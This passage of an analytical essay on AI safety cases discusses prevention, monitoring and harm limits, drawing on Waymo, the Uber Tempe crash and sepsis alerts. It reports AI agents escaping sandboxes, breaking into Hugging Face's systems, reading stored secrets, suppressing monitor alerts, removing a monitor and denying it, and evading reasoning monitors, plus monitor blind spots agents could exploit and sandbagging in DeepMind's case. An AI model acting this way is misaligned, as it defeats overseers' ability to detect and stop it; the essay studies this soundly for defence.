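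According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the comparison group, the average human fleet, includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles answers much of this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot match the two groups by time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and that none of its cities has much snow.

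The record also covers several years in which Waymo kept changing its software, so the average may not describe the current version. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals gives a rough estimate of 27 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, compared with about 161 expected from the benchmark. That is a reduction of 83%, almost the same as the overall figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found a reduction of 80%. The claim therefore looks well supported for injury crashes on surface streets.

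The claim is still not well supported for deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's whole distance. Federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. Waymo may not be to blame, but the death still counts because the comparison ignores blame for both Waymo and human drivers. With one death, Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles rises to about 435 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse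 fatal crashes separately.

None of these miles were on freeways. Waymo opened its robotaxi service on California freeways in November 2025, suspended it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways after three entered a closed construction area and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the problem had recurred after Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

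Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate could not have revealed the problem. A car among road workers is hazardous even if it hits nobody, and a company that counts only crashes will learn about the hazard late. In the same week, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data showed Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. The falling crash rate and the freeway ban are compatible because they concern different events on different roads. Waymo had already recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. In each case, it corrected its list of hazards after its cars had encountered them in traffic.

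### Cannot, will not, or blocked

Few AI developers have relevant experience comparable to those 271 million miles, and they cannot reasonably wait for the worst outcomes to happen so that they can count them. They need one of three kinds of reason to expect that the harm won't happen: the system cannot do it, the system is disposed not to do it, or something outside the system blocks it. Clymer and colleagues' arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control rest on these three reasons respectively.

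A model that can't write working code can't sabotage the shop's payment software, whatever instructions it receives. If the developer's red team has failed to get working code out of the model, the developer doesn't need to know how the model would use that ability. But a single success would refute the claim that the model can't write working code, and the claim may not hold for a more capable later model.

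When a model is able to cause a harm, the claim that the harm is prevented rests on the model's disposition not to cause it. The refund agent could probably write a convincing fake receipt for a customer who asked for one, so the shop relies on it to refuse. The evidence for that disposition is the model's behaviour across many situations, so the rule of three applies in full. Unlike a brake or a valve, a model might also recognise when it is being tested, and one that behaves well only then would produce the same clean test record as one that behaves well everywhere.

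A block works however badly the agent decides. If the payment system sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, the agent can't redirect the money to a fraudster's account. Engineers can read the rule and test it directly, and they can often check a few lines of ordinary code much more thoroughly than a language model. But a block covers only one route to harm. The agent might still refund the right card for goods that nobody returned, or a capable agent might find a way around the payment system altogether.

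In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between the first and last grounds. "The agent cannot delete the customer database" might mean that it lacks the skill or that it lacks the password. The claim about skill stops being true when the vendor supplies a better model, and the claim about the password stops being true when an employee shares it. A drafter who doesn't specify which meaning is intended can't tell the reviewer when the claim will stop being true.

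### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that rests mainly on the first ground. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The researchers, Phuong and colleagues, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally, even if it was misaligned. The argument has two steps:

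- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of what it is and of the setting in which it operates.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as its results on test tasks indicate.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the model's goals are, as long as the model would be caught.

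Six outsiders published a review of the case in April 2026, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Then they worked through it using Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might fail. Taking the role of people trying to show that the system was unsafe, they drew up their own routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-cases against the parts the argument most depended on.

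Their most damaging finding concerns the first step. DeepMind argued by analogy that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind this, and they offered two counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases the people involved had access to a powerful system and were not hiding anything, but the ordinary checks failed.

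Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as their threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker counterexample than they suggest. The CrowdStrike outage caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, well above the threshold. Both were accidents, and DeepMind's case is about scheming, but the top-level claim in its diagram isn't limited to scheming. A scheming model could also use the same gap in the checks that a mistake went through. Better tests of stealth wouldn't fix this step of the argument, because the dispute is about whether severe harm requires stealth.

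On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. The stealth tests overlapped, so they were less varied than one would expect from their number, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. This gap is especially serious for an argument from inability, because a failed attempt counts as evidence only if the model was performing as well as it could.

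Much of what the reviewers found missing was more basic:

- DeepMind did not define severe harm or set a target for the acceptable risk.
- It did not specify whether the "model" included the tools, memory and supporting software around it.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind's own staff or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.
- The case was supposed to cover immediate successor models for about four months, but with no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. Meanwhile, the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on, because they also make a model more useful.

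The reviewers also noticed a confusion between a model being unable to cause harm and being blocked from causing it. DeepMind presented an inability argument, but how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching it. If oversight is poor, even a model that is bad at scheming might succeed.

Some of this criticism may be harsher than the document deserves. The reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case for that purpose or meant it as research. They saw only what the company had published, so a hazard analysis missing from the paper may exist internally. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument and its own weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. That explicitness made the review possible, because test scores alone would have given the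 reviewers no argument to criticize.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that did things in use that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had trained the general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The behaviour appeared after some of OpenAI's staff began using the model under monitoring.

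In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public code repository. The sandbox was supposed to prevent outside access, but the model kept trying for an hour and got out. Earlier models in the same position had given up. In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and kept trying after a security scanner blocked its first attempt. It told the user that it was working around the scanner.

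The sandbox had looked sound partly because earlier models lacked persistence and stopped when they reached it, but OpenAI had just trained a model to be persistent. A test that ends after a few minutes can't show what a model does after an hour of failing. The second premise therefore failed, and the fourth was also in doubt, because the safeguard's record with one model didn't carry over to the next.

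OpenAI paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, made the model's actions more visible to users, and added a monitor that tracks each whole session and can pause it. OpenAI was now relying on both the model's disposition, which the training shapes, and external control, which the monitor provides. It could rely little on the claim that the model was incapable of causing harm, because the model had already shown what it could do.

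Before allowing limited use again, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and replayed them with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

A replay is a sensible way to check, after an incident, whether the new safeguards would have helped with the old failures, but it is weak support for a prevention claim. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed. If there were 30, and the safeguards missed no serious failures, the rule of three implies that the miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten. The company also notes that the model does not necessarily repeat its earlier actions, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards at all. And because the company chose situations in which the model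 had misbehaved, they do not represent ordinary work or future failures.

The severity ratings are also open to doubt. One of the missed actions that OpenAI lists as low-severity was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A rating based on what happened is reasonable for an incident log, but a safety case must account for what would have happened if the command had run.

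OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't say how many sessions or hours this covered, so an outside reader can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention.

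## The claim that failures are detected and acted on

Prevention misses some failures, as OpenAI learned when its long-running model got out of the sandbox. A detection claim covers those failures. Developers usually support this claim by testing a monitor, which is a person, program or model that watches the system in use and raises alerts. The test measures the share of failures that the monitor flags, but the share that somebody stops in time is smaller, sometimes much smaller.

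### From a flag to a stop

Stopping a failure in time takes a chain of six links:

1. The failure leaves a visible sign in the system's output, actions or records.
2. The monitor flags the sign.
3. The alert reaches someone who is able to act.
4. That person decides rightly.
5. The action works.
6. All of this happens before the harm.

Suppose the refund shop sets up a monitor to spot new kinds of forged receipt that its agent accepts. (The figures are again invented.) The monitor flags 95% of them. Of the alerts, 90% reach an employee who can block refunds, and the rest land in an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. The employee makes the right decision 90% of the time, and 95% of her blocks take effect before the fraudsters have made much use of the forgery. The shop's detection rate is therefore

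0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

Out of 100 new forgeries, the monitor flags 95, about 86 of those alerts reach the employee, she decides correctly on 77, and the shop blocks 73 in time. The safety case can therefore claim that the shop detects and blocks 73% of new forgeries in time, not 95%.

Even the 73% figure holds only if every forgery leaves a visible sign. If one in five forgeries looks exactly like a genuine receipt, the figure drops to 58%. The shop would not discover this by testing the monitor, because the shop can only plant forgeries it knows how to make.

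Raising the monitor's score from 95% to 99% lifts the detection rate only from 73% to 76%. Raising the two 90% figures to 95%, by having someone read the inbox at weekends and giving the employee clearer instructions, lifts it from 73% to 81%. The monitor is the easiest part to test, so a company can easily spend its money there and neglect the inbox.

The multiplication is valid only if the shop measures each figure on the cases that got through the previous step. An employee who is right about 90% of alerts on a quiet afternoon may do much worse during a holiday rush, when there are more forgeries and alerts and she has less time for each. An unannounced drill avoids this problem because the shop plants forgeries and counts how many its staff block in time. But drills produce strong evidence slowly. To support a 95% detection claim with 95% confidence, the shop would need 59 successes in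 a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

The shop also has to add up the delays. If the monitor runs every 30 minutes, an alert takes up to 15 minutes to reach the employee, she needs 20 minutes to investigate, and a block takes 5 minutes to reach the payment system, then the response can take 70 minutes. A claim that the shop stops new forgeries within an hour would sometimes be false even though everything worked as planned.

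### When nearly every alert is false

The employee's 90% also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are hazardous. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the hazardous actions, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
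| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor classifies 99% of the actions correctly, but 99% of its alerts are false. This is the base-rate problem. When hazardous actions are rare enough, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones.

At five minutes an alert, the review would take 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A reviewer would get through 96 alerts in an eight-hour day, and roughly one of them would be genuine. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right 99% of the time. Even a diligent reviewer would learn that each alert is almost certainly false, and she would have a reason to hurry because more are waiting. When a genuine alert arrived, she would be likely to look for the harmless explanation that fitted the previous hundred.

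Making a monitor more sensitive can therefore weaken a detection claim. Suppose the company lowers the alert threshold, raising sensitivity to 99% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The reviewers would then face about 50,000 false alerts. If this cuts the share of decisions they get right from 90% to 70%, and everything else in the shop's calculation stays the same, the detection rate falls from 73% to 59%.

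One remedy is to put a second, slower check between the monitor and the reviewers. If it passes 90% of the genuine alerts and 2% of the false ones, the reviewers receive about 285 alerts, of which 30% are genuine, and can finish in 24 hours. The company would miss about ten more hazards, and these figures hold only if the harmless actions that trigger the monitor don't also tend to trigger the second check. Another remedy is to choose a less disruptive response. Pausing an agent for ten minutes does little harm when the alert is false, so a company can do it far more often than it could call an engineer at night.

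OpenAI has published figures for the monitor it runs on internal coding agents. According to AINews, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none in the top category. A small team can properly investigate that many alerts, about seven a day. They amount to fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, so the false-alarm rate at that severity must be very low. The figures don't show how many failures the monitor catches, because a monitor that misses nearly everything also raises few alerts. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, which tested 2025 models, found that the best monitor would have had to flag over a fifth of harmless actions to catch most sabotage.

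### The Tempe crash

Engineers sometimes deal with false alarms by making the machine wait before it reacts. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. In its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds:

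| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
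| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when it first detected Herzberg. A car braking hard from that speed can stop in roughly three seconds, so there was enough time to stop. The software used most of that time trying to classify her. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of where she was heading. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

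Uber had added the one-second delay because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The delay was supposed to give the system time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. But the car didn't warn the operator until the delay had ended, and she had been watching a television programme on her phone.

The Board gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people who watch a reliable machine to stop paying attention. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Unlike the reviewer with 10,094 alerts, she spent hour after hour in a car that needed nothing from her, but the effect on her attention was much the same.

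A test of the sensors alone would have counted this as a successful detection 5.6 seconds before impact. But the safety of Uber's car depended on it braking in time, and the relevant figure for braking was 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Alerts that doctors act on

Hospitals have better evidence than most industries on what happens after an alert, because researchers can count how many patients survive. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. When a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjusting for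 how ill the patients were.

All these patients had sepsis and the software flagged all of them, so its sensitivity can't explain the difference. The prompt response might, but staff may also confirm an alert more quickly when the case is clear, and clear cases may be easier to treat. The adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) describes a trial in Taiwan that avoided this problem by assigning the alerts at random. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI model read each patient's electrocardiogram and estimated the risk of death. Physicians received warnings about high-risk patients in one group but not in the other. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other. The benefit appeared mainly among patients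 the model had rated high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

The reduction is about seven deaths per 1,000 patients, though the true effect could be close to zero (the 95% interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates, runs from 0.70 to 0.99). Still, the result covers every step from the warning to the patient's outcome. The researchers did not need to estimate how many physicians read the warning, how many believed it, or whether the treatment worked, because a failure at any of these points would have made the difference in deaths smaller.

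An AI developer could copy this design for common, minor failures, such as wrong refunds. It is useless for severe failures, because they are too rare to count and nobody would agree to withhold the alerts. An AI agent may well also interfere with its monitor, a problem that does not arise when an electrocardiogram monitors a patient's heart.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the evaluation of hacking ability they were taking.

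These were internal evaluations. OpenAI had switched off some protections to find out what the models could do, and its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and unauthorised action, were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The incident is therefore little evidence of how well the safeguards in OpenAI's products work. But the company's ordinary security tools were running, and people were on call to respond to them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates and times to trace what happened after each warning.

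During training, agents had started leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant only to supply software packages. They had also used the server to reach the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent doing both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the next incident, in July.

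On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

By this point the alert had reached the right people and they had correctly identified the cause, but they made the wrong decision. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. An agent in a hacking test might be expected to scan a network, so tracing the activity to the test could have made it seem sufficiently explained. The agents had obtained administrator access to the server the day before, and went on using it for another week.

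The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken over the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about, brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, the agents were on the internet again by another route, and later that day they rebuilt the message board.

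This time people did act, but their fix lasted less than two days. They had repaired one weakness in a server, when the problem was a group of persistent agents sharing what they learned. OpenAI says this happened because the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board. Yet a team at the company had noticed it in May, and responders had found it again and described it on 27 June.

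Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied private data. OpenAI did not know this was happening, so it did nothing to stop them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of one of the underlying machines. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

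The response came eight and a half days after the agents first accessed Hugging Face's secrets, early on 11 July, and six days after the intrusion ended. This event would therefore count as a complete miss under a detection claim, although OpenAI's tools had raised genuine alerts before and after it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. To judge how unreasonable it was, an outsider would need to know how many other alerts the on-call staff handled that month and how many were harmless. The failure to pass on the May observation of disallowed internet access is harder to excuse, because a team had already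 confirmed that access.

OpenAI's tools did not always detect failures first. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a separate case in which agents filled a public wiki with their messages. The wiki's volunteer moderator restored the front page nine times, and no automated monitor detected the activity.

OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, staff looked at a genuine alert and saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it, because they could not have shown that the alert was false. The rule is practical only while false alarms are few or easy to dismiss. With the 10,094 alerts in the earlier example, unclear cases would keep halting legitimate work, and staff would be under pressure to call them false.

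### The monitoring system of October 2026

On 29 October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company described the monitoring system that it had expanded after the incident. It has four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* sets out in some detail:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They are cheap to run, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little.
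- Layer 1 is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
- Layer 2 is an AI investigator that reconstructs what happened. It can read the available transcripts and run code to check the evidence.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other records from outside the conversation, and decides whether to alert a person.

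The design is a longer version of the second check described above. Tests that need little compute remove most of the harmless activity, and tests that need more reduce the rest to an amount that people can handle. Activity from training runs for the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1.

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. This is the most useful part of the design for a safety case, because it gives an estimate of what the probes miss. If a million sessions passed the probes in a month, OpenAI would send 50,000 of them for review. If the later layers found five real problems among those, the probes would probably have missed about 100 in total. If they found none, then by the rule of three, the probes could still have missed up to 60. The estimate leaves out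 any problem that layer 1 also fails to recognise. The sample also does little to catch any particular failure, since 19 in 20 of those the probes miss will not be in it.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI has not published detection rates for its monitor, so outsiders cannot quantify how reliably it detects failures. The company did say that its highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

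But false alarms have limited where OpenAI can use such alerts. The system pages people at any hour only for training of the most advanced models. For other work, it pages them only during working hours, and for internal Codex traffic paging is off. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in a week, so if an evaluation goes wrong at six on a Friday evening, the alert may not reach anyone until Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would make the working hours matter much less. On 9 November it also announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, listed on its *Safety* news page.

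The version of the monitoring system that covers customers' use of the most capable models doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. A bank that relied on this in its safety case would therefore have to provide someone to decide how to respond, and evidence that this person decides well.

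### The replay and the September case

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could access external services.

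The replay shows that the agents' records contained signs that current monitors can recognise, and that the automatic part of the chain is fast enough to make a difference. This was not obvious in advance. If the agents had left nothing suspicious in their reasoning or actions, monitoring would not have helped.

The recording can't show that the responders would have stopped the run. They received a genuine alert on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing makes a better decision more likely, but a recording can't show whether staff follow the rule.

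The people who built OpenAI's expanded system had also studied this incident for weeks, so it would have been surprising if the system had missed it. Like the replays OpenAI ran for its long-running model, this replay does not represent ordinary work, so it does not show how many false alerts the same settings would produce on a normal day. Diario TI points out that nobody independent has published a validation of the result.

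The 30 minutes also needs a defined starting point. The technical report puts the agents' first connection to the internet after the repair at 00:06 on 8 July, and their first access to Hugging Face's secrets at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that first connection would have come about 76 hours before the break-in. OpenAI's "more than 30 hours" suggests that it may be counting from a later event, such as the night of 9 July, when an agent that had already taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls. If so, the agents had been reaching the internet for well over a day before the event OpenAI is counting from.

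The September case is better evidence because it was live. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened containment.

In this case, an alert promptly led to human review, and then to a decision that had a downside for the company. But the 18 minutes cover only the time until the review began, and a detection claim needs the time until somebody cut the model off. The case also comes from the kind of training for which OpenAI pages people around the clock, so we can't assume the same speed for an evaluation at a weekend. Nor does one success tell us what fraction of escapes the monitors catch, because nobody can count the escapes that went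 unnoticed.

### Agents that the monitor does not see

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. They looked at the version in place up to 21 July, before most of the expansion. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

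The calculation should also include the share of the agent's decisions that the monitor sees. If the refund shop's monitor saw only 75% of them, its 73% claim would fall to 55%, and at 94% it would fall to 69%. Both figures assume that failures are equally common among the decisions the monitor doesn't see. An agent trying to evade its monitor would concentrate its failures there, which would make the true figures lower.

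The reviewers also found that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. No test of how accurately the monitor assesses a transcript would reveal this problem, because the test supplies the transcript. The reviewers found other weaknesses that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from the monitor.

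OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had not verified this, and Diario TI reports that METR later corrected its notice because one fix was still in progress. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The findings are probably reliable as a list of weaknesses, since OpenAI had no reason to leave in criticism that was wrong, but they are less useful as evidence that no other weaknesses exist.

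Agents have since weakened the monitoring without outside help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 3 October one of OpenAI's coding agents suppressed the alerts that its monitor sent to people, and that on 6 October another removed a monitor from the software it was working on and then denied doing so. In the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, so checking the monitor alone would have shown it working normally. The agents were doing routine engineering work, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It now plans to require a monitoring safety case for each category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

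The link OpenAI can do least about is whether a failure leaves a visible sign. Its monitors rely heavily on the reasoning models write as they work, and the agents in July were remarkably open in theirs about what they were doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves it out. Later models appear to be leaving out more. Britain's AI Security Institute found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

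Training can make misconduct harder to detect. If a developer gives a model a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it. OpenAI has seen this happen, so when a monitor flags something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example. The training may then go on rewarding the misconduct, unless OpenAI corrects it by some other means. OpenAI accepts that risk to keep the reasoning readable, because if a model learned to hide its intentions, monitors could rely only on its actions. Network logs would still record an agent's connection to the internet, but only after it had got out.

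## The claim that accumulated harm stays within a limit

Even when detection works, some harm happens before anybody can stop a failure. A bounding claim limits the total.

### From one action to a total

Suppose a restaurant chain lets an AI agent order ingredients from its suppliers, and the ordering system rejects any order above £500. This limits each order but not the total, so an agent that places 60 bad orders in an hour can still waste £30,000.

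The total depends on how fast the agent can act and how long it keeps going. In T hours it can place at most 60 × T orders of £500 each, so the loss is at most £30,000 × T. If the ordering system also enforces a spending cap of £8,000 an hour, the loss is at most £8,000 × T. Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts:

harm before the stop ≤ min(actions per hour × greatest harm per action, cap per hour) × response time in hours

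If the chain's staff need three hours to notice a failure and stop the agent, the chain can lose at most £24,000. Without the hourly cap, it could lose up to £90,000. If the chain lowers the maximum order to £100, the agent can spend only £6,000 an hour, so the hourly cap no longer has any effect and the maximum loss falls to £18,000.

Every number in the formula has to be a maximum. The ordering system must enforce the rate of sixty orders an hour, because an agent that normally places ten might place thousands when it goes wrong. The formula must also use the longest response time. If staff respond within three hours in 95% of incidents, the £24,000 limit may not hold in the other 5%. A counter that resets on the hour can also let through an extra hour's spending, as with the refund shop.

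The limit also has to be in the same units as the harm. The ordering system counts money spent on ingredients, but a £40 order for the wrong flour could put a customer with an allergy in hospital. The chain can therefore claim that the agent will waste at most £24,000 in three hours, but not that this is the most harm the agent will do.

### A limit that holds when nobody notices

The £24,000 limit holds only if somebody stops the agent within three hours. Otherwise, the loss can keep growing under the hourly cap, as it would for the refund shop over an unattended weekend.

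An unconditional limit doesn't depend on detection. The chain could give the agent a budget of £40,000 a week and have the ordering system reject all further orders once that is spent, until the purchasing manager approves more. The agent could then waste at most £40,000 that week. With both limits in place, the chain loses at most £24,000 if staff respond in time and at most £40,000 if they don't.

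The limit still depends on the ordering system enforcing the budget, and on what happens when the money runs out. If a script renews the budget every Monday, the budget limits only weekly spending, and a fault that goes unnoticed for four weeks can cost £160,000. A manager who approves every request for more money without checking it has much the same effect.

Tight budgets also cause problems. If the chain normally spends £25,000 a week but needs £38,000 in the week before Christmas, a £30,000 budget would leave its kitchens short of food that week. A £40,000 budget avoids this, but in an ordinary week it lets a faulty agent spend £15,000 more than the chain normally does. The chain could raise the budget only for December, which would keep the limit tighter for the rest of the year, but somebody would then have to have permission to raise it.

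### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading failure of 1 August 2012, one of the counterexamples DeepMind's reviewers raised, is the best-documented example of what happens without a working limit on accumulated harm. It involved automated trading software rather than AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the proceedings without admitting or denying the findings.

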